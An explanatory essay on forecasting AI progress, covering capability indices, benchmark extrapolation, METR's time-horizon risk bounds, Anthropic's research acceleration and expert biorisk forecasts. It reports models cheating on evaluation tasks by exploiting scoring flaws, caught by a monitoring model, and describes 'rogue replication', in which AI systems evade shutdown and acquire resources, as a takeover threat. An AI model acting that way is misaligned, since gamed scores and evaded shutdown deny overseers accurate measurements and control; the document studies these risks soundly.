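A capability index avoids depending on one suite of tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses a model from psychological testing called item response theory, in which the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$s_{mb} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

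Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The formula has the same form as METR's, but METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. Epoch estimates difficulty and capability together from the models' scores.

On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and an $\alpha_b$ of 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 should score 50%, one at 150 should score 88%, and one at 130 should score 12%. Few benchmarks are useful for comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026, because the older model fails nearly everything on the newer tests and the newer model passes nearly everything on the old ones. Models from the years between have scores on both kinds of test, so they link the two ends of the scale. If few models have both scores, or if some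 models' training data included the answers, the resulting error carries over into the long-run trend.

The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes them by assigning scores to two reference models. To look for a change of slope, an analyst can then fit two straight lines that meet at a date $\tau$:

$$C(t) = c_0 + b_1 t + b_2 \max(0,\, t-\tau)$$

The slope is $b_1$ before $\tau$ and $b_1 + b_2$ after it. The analyst tries many values of the break date $\tau$, keeps the one with the smallest squared error, and checks whether the bend improves the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. This check must account for the number of dates tried, because the best of them will improve the fit somewhat even when the true trend is straight.

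Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, placed the break in April 2024. The best score then grew by about 15 points a year, some 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Later models offer a test of this result. GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a score of 150. Extrapolating from that score to September 2026 gives 166 at the faster rate and 159 at the slower one. Epoch's score for GPT-6 Astra in that month was 167.

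One model is a small test, but its score fits the new slope much better than a return to the old one. A single result cannot confirm the exact month of the break. Old scores also move slightly between editions because Epoch re-estimates the whole index as it adds results.

Naam describes a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. If ECI grows 8 points a year, the horizon would double every seven and a half months, and at 15 points a year it would double every four months. These rates match METR's long-run and more recent trends fairly well, partly because the rule comes from models that appear in both series.

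Because the units are arbitrary, a straight line on this scale might bend on another equally reasonable one. The choice of baseline also matters, because ordinary growth looks like an acceleration when it follows a slow period. When METR reviewed Anthropic's internal index in autumn 2026, it cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

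### From release date to benchmark score

A developer may want to forecast one particular score, for instance on a cyber benchmark that its safety policy refers to. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line through them must fail eventually. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways round this. Two of them fit an S-shaped curve directly to the release date or to the computation used in training. The other four go through an intermediate measure of general ability, $z$, in two steps:

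$$z = cx + d, \qquad y = \sigma(ez + f)$$

Here $x$ is the release date or the logarithm of the training computation, and $y$ is the benchmark score. They fitted the straight line only to frontier models, those that no earlier model (or no model trained with less computation) had outscored. They fitted the S-curve to all models, assuming that general ability relates to benchmark scores in the same way for frontier models as for the rest.

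They tried two measures for $z$. One was Elo, a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' replies. The other was PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models.

They backtested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. These are the typical errors for frontier models (root mean squared, in percentage points):

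| Intermediate measure | From training computation | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

In the backtest, release date predicted better than computation when combined with either intermediate measure, PC-1 or Elo, perhaps because it also reflects improvements in training methods. PC-1 did slightly better than Elo, but Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Elo for their forecasts because nearly all frontier models had public Elo ratings. They warn that some test periods lasted only two months, so the backtest provides little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

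In February 2025, they forecast scores for January 2026 on three benchmarks of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. The agent's software and instructions make a large difference. With their simple setup, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, while the best public setup for the same model solved 62.2%. They therefore made separate forecasts for simple and highly optimised agents:

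| Benchmark | Simple agent, January 2026 | Optimised agent, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, experts score 1) | 0.73 | No forecast |

SWE-bench Verified is the easiest of these to check, because developers regularly publish scores on it. The best score was about 75% in August 2025, according to a comment in tdo's discussion, and about 81% in early 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 led. The forecast of 87% was about six points too high, within the typical error of the backtest.

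Six points represent more progress near the top of an S-curve than in the middle. Pimpale and colleagues expected 90% around March 2026, and at that pace their curve would have passed 81% about three months before January. They had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because they fitted them mostly to models from before developers began training models to reason at length before answering. On this benchmark, their forecast was too high.

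The benchmark may explain some of the shortfall. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of those audited had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the remaining problems might therefore score only about 84%, unless it also passed some of the faulty tests by guessing or memorization. Pimpale and colleagues had assumed a ceiling of 100%.

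OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training, which pushes scores up. Because there are errors in both directions, the close match between forecast and outcome is weaker evidence for the method than it first appears. A developer using this approach should first estimate the benchmark's true ceiling, since a curve that levels off at 84% looks much like one that levels off at 100% until it is near the top.

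The uncertainty also differed greatly between benchmarks. For RE-Bench, the median forecast for matching human experts was December 2026, but the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval that wide would help little in deciding when to prepare stronger safeguards.

### Whether benchmark trends carry over to real work

These methods extrapolate scores on tasks that a computer can mark automatically. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that this makes METR's tasks a poor guide to real jobs, since the tasks involve no other people or agents and rarely limit resources or penalize mistakes. He also objects that the people whose completion times set the scale were few and unrepresentative. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks differ from real jobs. They scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment, and found that models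 did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But performance improved at a similar rate on the more and less messy tasks.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the analysis beyond software to fields such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, where the data were less reliable. It found similar exponential trends, but the time horizons differed widely between fields. Forecasters can therefore apply the growth rate from software to other fields with more confidence than the time horizon.

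Naam goes further, claiming that benchmark trends overstate both how much AI can do in real research and how quickly it is improving. Using records of work inside OpenAI and Google, he calculates that models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. METR horizons estimated from ECI scores are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one.

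Part of the gap comes from whose working time is used to measure task length. Kwa and colleagues tested models on real work from METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the models' success matched what the contractors' times would predict. METR's scale resembles contractor time. If the estimates of task length at OpenAI reflect its own experts' time, a 33-fold gap would shrink to about 2- to 7-fold. Naam knows of this difference but puts it at up to tenfold, which leaves more of the gap unexplained.

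A constant 33-fold gap would delay the forecasts by five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months, without changing their slope. Naam's more important claim is therefore that the gap is growing. He finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI rose far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts.

The success level makes a large difference here. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, in the November edition, reports that agents' estimated success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. A logistic curve can be drawn through each month's pair of figures, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges:

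| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's recent trend, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. This is a rough calculation from two data points a month, and the 80% figures extrapolate well below the tasks that OpenAI reported in those ranges. But it suggests that agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. On METR's tasks, the two horizons had grown together. Naam's evidence for slow progress is therefore mainly evidence about reliability, which Marcus said the 50% chart leaves out.

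The mix of tasks may have changed too. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents grew by 62% from September to October. If researchers hand over harder work as agents improve, the success rate for tasks of a given length will understate the improvement. Success also varies with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* also gives OpenAI's figures of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. A shift of work between these categories could change the overall success rate even if the agents stayed the same.

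Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, cites Naam's chart as a reason to distrust forecasts of very rapid change. The blogger Zvi had made the opposing case in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a few days before Naam's essay. He notes that many forecasters expected benchmark trends to slow, but the trends sped up instead, an outcome to which Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had given a probability of about 4%. Zvi nonetheless thinks some people are overreacting and advises planning for both fast and slow progress.

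For its November update, METR tested models on some of the work that automatic marking does not cover. Its staff asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems and judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a gap at one date, so METR would need to repeat the same tasks with later models to find out whether it is closing.

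How well a 50% horizon on well-defined tasks predicts misuse depends partly on the attack. It may be a fair guide to attacks such as running malware or guessing a password, where an attacker can often check automatically for success and try again after a failure. A long intrusion into a defended network, where one mistake can alert the defenders, depends much more on reliability and judgement. A developer that projects one benchmark trend onto both kinds of attack may predict that a model will manage the intrusion sooner than it actually does, and may underestimate the threat from simpler attacks.

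## Risk assessments that projected a trend, and what followed

In November 2025, METR extrapolated its time-horizon trend to judge how dangerous OpenAI's models could become over the next six months. It had just tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a new coding model, and found no break in the trend. It concluded that if progress stayed on trend, OpenAI's models would pose a very low risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems overpower human institutions.

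METR considered two developments that it thinks would make a takeover much more plausible. One was AI speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold. The other was "rogue replication", in which AI systems evade shutdown and acquire the resources they need to run without human help. Either could happen inside a company before it releases a model, so METR assessed future development as well as the finished model. It did not assess misuse or general sabotage of the developer's work.

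### How METR set the bound

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. This was slightly longer than GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, and lay between the predictions of a seven-month and a four-month doubling time. METR then projected the trend in three steps:

1. It resampled its data many times (a bootstrap). Each sample gave a growth rate for OpenAI's models and a time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
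2. It extended each horizon at the matching growth rate, starting 60 days early because OpenAI might already have been using an equally capable model internally.
3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections.

Suppose one sample gives a horizon of four hours that doubles every six months, and another gives two hours that doubles every four months. With the 60-day shift, the projection starts about seven months before mid-April 2026, so the first sample projects 9 hours for April and the second projects 6.7 hours. Across all samples, the 97.5th percentile for April was 13 hours 25 minutes.

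Without the shift, a simple projection from 2 hours 42 minutes gives about 4.4 hours in April if the horizon doubles every seven months, or 6.4 hours if it doubles every four. The bound was two to three times as high as these projections, so it left a fair amount of room for error.

METR acknowledged many other ways to extrapolate, and judged that most would give an upper bound below 20 hours. It used 20 hours as its general ceiling, and confidential information from OpenAI made it more confident in that figure. The measured horizon would have had to double about every ten weeks to reach the ceiling by mid-April, even with the 60-day head start.

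### From task length to risk

METR then had to judge what a model with a 20-hour horizon could do. It would still fail about half the time at 20-hour tasks, such as writing a text-based adventure game to a specification. METR expected the model's 80% horizon to be about a quarter as long, so it would fail more than a fifth of the time on many day-long tasks.

Speeding up research tenfold requires much more reliability than that. If a person has to check the AI's code, and checking takes more than a tenth as long as writing it by hand, the work can't go ten times faster even if the AI writes instantly. Rogue replication would also require reliability, because the AI would have to keep its resources while police and fraud investigators tried to stop it.

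METR also treated benchmark results as a rough upper limit on real-world ability. Agents that could solve many hour-long programming tasks had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. In METR's study of experienced open-source developers in early 2025, AI gave little or no productivity benefit, although the best models then had time horizons of about an hour.

These arguments make the conclusion more convincing, but they rest on judgement, and METR attached no probability to "very low". The figure of 13 hours 25 minutes is much easier to check.

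METR also relied on assurances that it did not verify. OpenAI said, for example, that it had not trained the model directly to hide misaligned reasoning and knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text before publication. METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

### Comparing the bound with later models

The longest horizons that METR measured in the following months belonged to Anthropic's models:

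| Model or projection | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 h 42 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min, after METR's correction |
| METR's upper bound for OpenAI | April 2026 | 13 h 25 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | At least 16 h |

Opus 4.6 came within an hour and a half of the upper bound of 13 hours 25 minutes two months early, and Mythos Preview exceeded it. METR had started from an OpenAI model and used the growth rate of OpenAI's models, so neither result refutes its projection. But as a limit for the whole industry, the bound would probably have been too low by April.

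For OpenAI, the company's records of its own research work allow only a loose check. They imply a 50% horizon of 51 minutes of experts' working time for March 2026, which converts to between 4 and 15 hours of contractors' time. That range is consistent with the bound but too wide to test it.

METR had also changed its task suite and corrected its method since November. If the bound had shifted as much as other models' horizons did, it would have been about 17 to 21 hours on the new scale. Opus 4.6 would then be well below it, and Mythos Preview could be above or below it.

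The original suite could barely measure horizons as long as the bound. To find its limits, METR scored an imaginary agent that matched the best result any real agent achieved on each task. Its horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without seven tasks that METR considered faulty. METR noted that these figures were too generous because they combined each agent's luckiest results.

The uncertainty for real models was also large. The interval for Opus 4.5 extended past 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR therefore could not clearly rule out a horizon above its ceiling for a model released in the same month as the projection.

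### How cheating and faulty tasks affect the horizon

Models sometimes cheat on tests by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. A monitoring model flagged 27 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 385 runs on the longer tasks, and METR confirmed cheating in 14. Counting those 14 runs as failures shortened the horizon by about an hour. Removing the seven faulty tasks lengthened it again:

| Treatment | 50% time horizon |
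|---|---|
| Cheating counts as failure, all tasks included | 2 h 42 min |
| Cheating counts as failure, faulty tasks removed | 3 h 28 min |
| Cheating counts as success, all tasks included | About 3 h 50 min |
| Cheating counts as success, faulty tasks removed | About 5 h 15 min |

METR used the first figure. Removing the faulty tasks would have lengthened GPT-5's horizon by the same 28%, so removing them makes little difference to the growth rate. But whether a horizon stays below a safety ceiling depends on its level as well as its growth rate. If the April bound rose in proportion to the starting horizon, it would be about 17 hours with the second figure and 26 hours with the last, and 26 hours is above METR's ceiling.

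The 26-hour figure is an extreme case because it counts cheating as success, which is hard to defend. METR considered even a horizon of 5 hours 15 minutes "far from concerning", and said that none of these checks changed its overall assessment. Still, decisions about a small fraction of the test runs and tasks could close much of the gap between the projection and the ceiling.

### How well the risk judgement held up

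The evidence supports METR's conclusion about automated research better than it supports the numerical bound. A year later, METR estimated that Anthropic, whose models had the longest horizons in early 2026, was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That estimate doesn't measure the speed of individual researchers, but it does not suggest a tenfold acceleration.

METR's caution about reliability also looks justified. It had expected 80% horizons to be about a quarter as long as 50% horizons, but The Decoder reports an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Opus 4.5, less than a tenth of its 50% horizon. A model can therefore approach a ceiling on the 50% horizon while remaining unreliable on much shorter tasks.

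The assessment was also limited in scope. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026 that involved autonomous agents. A model can break into a computer system without speeding up research tenfold or surviving on its own, so even a correct forecast of low risk from METR's two scenarios would not have warned anyone about such incidents.

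### A trend break at Anthropic

In 2025, METR warned that a trend break would undermine its projection for OpenAI. A year later, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported such a break at Anthropic. METR dated the faster growth from October 2025, a month before it published the OpenAI projection. At that point, there were too few new models to reveal a change.

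A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks on the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models grew before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate.

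*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the new trend in Anthropic's index as 29 points a year, which implies an old rate of about 15. Someone who extended the old trend from October 2025 would have been 14 points too low a year later. As a rule of thumb, five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so the projected horizon would have been too short by a factor of about seven, though the rule may not hold exactly for this index.

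After five months, the same break would have made the projection wrong by a factor of about 2.2. METR's bound for OpenAI was two to three times a simple projection. A margin of that size could have covered a break like Anthropic's for roughly five to seven months, but it would have been far too small after a year.

### How the estimate depends on the data

Anthropic had already reported a 1.7-fold acceleration in the system card for Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae, METR's figure was higher because it included new, unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express reports that these are codenamed Models 2, 3 and 4 and that Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026.

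These models also affect the interpretation. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi argues that the public models alone could support a different account, in which capability jumped once with Mythos and then grew at the old rate. He thinks that the unreleased models rule this out. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.)

dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and agreed that a single jump did not fit. But a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fitted quite well. This version implies growth of about 25 points a year instead of 29. The difference after a year would be about four points, or less than one doubling of the time horizon, so both versions call for a much steeper projection than the old trend.

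The date of the break can matter more. In April 2026, Anthropic fitted its own data twice, placing the break at a different model each time. The growth rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6, which was released about ten weeks later. Mythos Preview provided almost all the evidence about growth after Opus 4.6, so one strong model could make the new trend extremely steep.

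The later models allow a rough check of those two estimates. The November trend of 29 points a year was almost the same as the 28.8 that Anthropic had obtained with the earlier break, and less than half the other estimate of 67.4. The comparison is not independent, because both trends include some of the same models. But it favours the fit with more data after the break, which is consistent with the bias-variance argument.

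Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses, so METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't cover every reasonable choice of method. The estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

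Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the speedup were near 1.3 times or 3 times. That range seems to describe the uncertainty more fairly than the statistical interval alone.

The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, which a computer can usually mark. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that AI may not have improved as quickly at messier work. Naam makes the same objection to benchmark forecasts. However, METR also saw signs that growth in the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, according to the German translation of its summary, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

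### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration had not come from faster growth in its training computation. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it called this very uncertain. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

Some of the evidence came from informal polls of Anthropic's employees. Those who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Employees had put little effort into them, and a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

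Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold productivity gain, taken literally, would mean AI was as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Its author thought a gain this large was very unlikely.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain." Kwa (2026) put the same figure into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues at METR disagreed.

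A large increase in researchers' output can produce a much smaller increase in the rate of progress, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and AI assistance doesn't supply more of it. If the rate of progress grew with the square root of researchers' output, for example, a fourfold increase in output would double the rate, and a twelvefold increase would multiply it by about 3.5.

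The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests another cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. Coding agents were too weak then to explain the change. Anthropic's models show no such break in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from such training a year later.

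If OpenAI had already sped up in 2024, the industry's growth rate was already high before October 2025, which would help explain why METR found an acceleration of only 1.4 times when it included all developers. An earlier speed-up at OpenAI also fits METR's view that factors other than AI assistance mattered in late 2025.

If a better training method is the main cause of the faster growth, the rate may have risen only once, and a straight line at the new rate would be a reasonable projection. If AI assistance is the main cause, better models should speed up research further, and a straight line would soon be too low. nostalgebraist sees roughly straight growth since the break, though the data are sparse. METR's summary mentions signs that some growth rates have risen again recently.

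METR also found no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, because its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. The old growth rate probably no longer describes Anthropic's models, but the evidence that the rate keeps rising is still weak.

### What Anthropic redacted

Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Zvi notes that the redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks.

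METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, and had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. But it acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public would have to trust its judgement more than METR would like. Other forecasters can therefore use METR's estimate of about two but can't check how much of the supporting evidence points towards further acceleration.

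### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR also reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report did not adequately support it.

Much of the criticism concerned Anthropic's survey of employees about their use of the model. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, a possibility missing from the report.

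METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because, since the model's release, METR's own tests had suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report still relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

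By August the focus was on how much AI was speeding up research, rather than on full automation. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic was less confident in this assessment than before, because its most concrete tests were saturating and no longer detected improvements in its models.

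*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August report was less certain than the public one. Anthropic's central estimate was slightly below a factor of two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

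METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. After METR published its assessment in November, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further. Zvi quotes her as saying that, from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's safety policy, Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

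The data can't clearly show whether Anthropic is above or below a factor of two. If the uncertainty above METR's estimate of 1.9 roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure exceeds two. A developer would already have acted if its rule was to act unless it could rule out a factor of two, but not if its rule was to wait until the best estimate passed two.

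The answer also depends on what progress is compared with. METR's figure of 1.9 is relative to Anthropic's own past rate of progress, whereas Anthropic's August statement compared its research with what it would achieve without AI. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, progress without that extra help would be about 1.18 times the old rate, and AI would be speeding it up by a factor of only 1.6. This leaves out any help AI was already giving before October 2025, so the full effect would be larger.

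Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to METR on 5 November in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to determine by how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but justified them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood in relation to its safety policy.

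## Expert forecasts of misuse risk and their outcomes

Projections such as METR's describe what a model may be able to do, but not how much more harm people would cause with it. Murray and colleagues wanted a formula that converts a model's capability into a level of risk, but they judged the links between the two too complex for one. They asked experts instead, as the nuclear industry does for some of its estimates. Experts have made similar forecasts about biological weapons, and some of their assumptions can now be checked.

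### A risk estimate with a condition attached

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a study from July 2025. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a strong record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. It asked them how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how their answers would change in each of thirteen scenarios where tests in early 2026 showed that AI models had some new capability.

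The median expert's baseline forecast was 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if models matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

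In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected models to match the virologists on the test only after 2030. Because so much depended on this condition, the researchers had human teams take the test for comparison. They found that models had already passed the threshold, with OpenAI's o3 doing so by April 2025.

### When the date is wrong but the condition holds

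Let $E$ be the epidemic and $C$ the event that models match the virologists. A consistent forecaster's baseline is then

$$P(E) = P(C)\,P(E \mid C) + \big(1 - P(C)\big)\,P(E \mid \text{not } C)$$

Someone who answers 0.3% for $P(E)$ and 1.5% for $P(E \mid C)$ can give $C$ a probability of at most 20%, because $P(C) \times P(E \mid C)$ cannot exceed $P(E)$. If they give $C$ a probability of 5%, their estimate of $E$ without the match is about 0.24%. When they learn that $C$ has happened, their estimate of $E$ rises to 1.5%. Being wrong about the date of the match does not by itself give them a reason to change their estimate of $P(E \mid C)$.

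Experts might revise a conditional forecast once its condition is met. If a model passes a test years earlier than expected, the test may have been a poorer sign of dangerous skill than it seemed. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that people who ask conditional questions usually also want to know about causes. A conditional forecast doesn't isolate them. An expert asked to imagine models beating virologists by early 2026 may have pictured AI advancing quickly in every field, and those other advances could account for part of the fivefold increase in forecast risk.

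*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a second survey that allows a rough check. The institute questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts after it had published o3's result. Their median risk for 2028 was 0.3%, although the condition for 1.5% had been met. The new question was also broader, counting outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damages as well as those with 100,000 deaths. The two surveys had different respondents, so the lower figure doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. But it is a good reason not to replace 0.3% with 1.5% automatically once a model passes the test.

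Neither the 1.5% nor the 0.3% estimate of the risk of an epidemic in 2028 is an observed rate. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that no AI-enabled biological attack on the scale people fear has happened yet. By the rule of three, it would take about 200 years without such an epidemic to rule out a constant risk of 1.5% a year. Waiting for data from 2028 won't help much, because the probability of no epidemic that year is 98.5% on the higher estimate and 99.7% on the lower one, so that outcome would barely favour the lower estimate.

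### A laboratory trial with novices

Researchers can, however, measure some of the steps between a test score and an epidemic. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) made the largest attempt, a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory to work alone on tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

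The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Of the 77 people with models, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by about three quarters. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

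Other measurements from the trial suggest that the models helped a little. People with models did better at four of the five tasks and at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and they finished the cell-culture task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model chosen after the trial, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial found no significant effect, but this does not show that the models had no effect.

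Participants often didn't make full use of the models. Four in ten never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Some commentators took the result as evidence that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that text can't teach. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reached a different conclusion after examining the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 people as getting a planning step right that needed only a computer, but only 29 went on to use a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part could have been as high as 41%, about twice what the original count implied.

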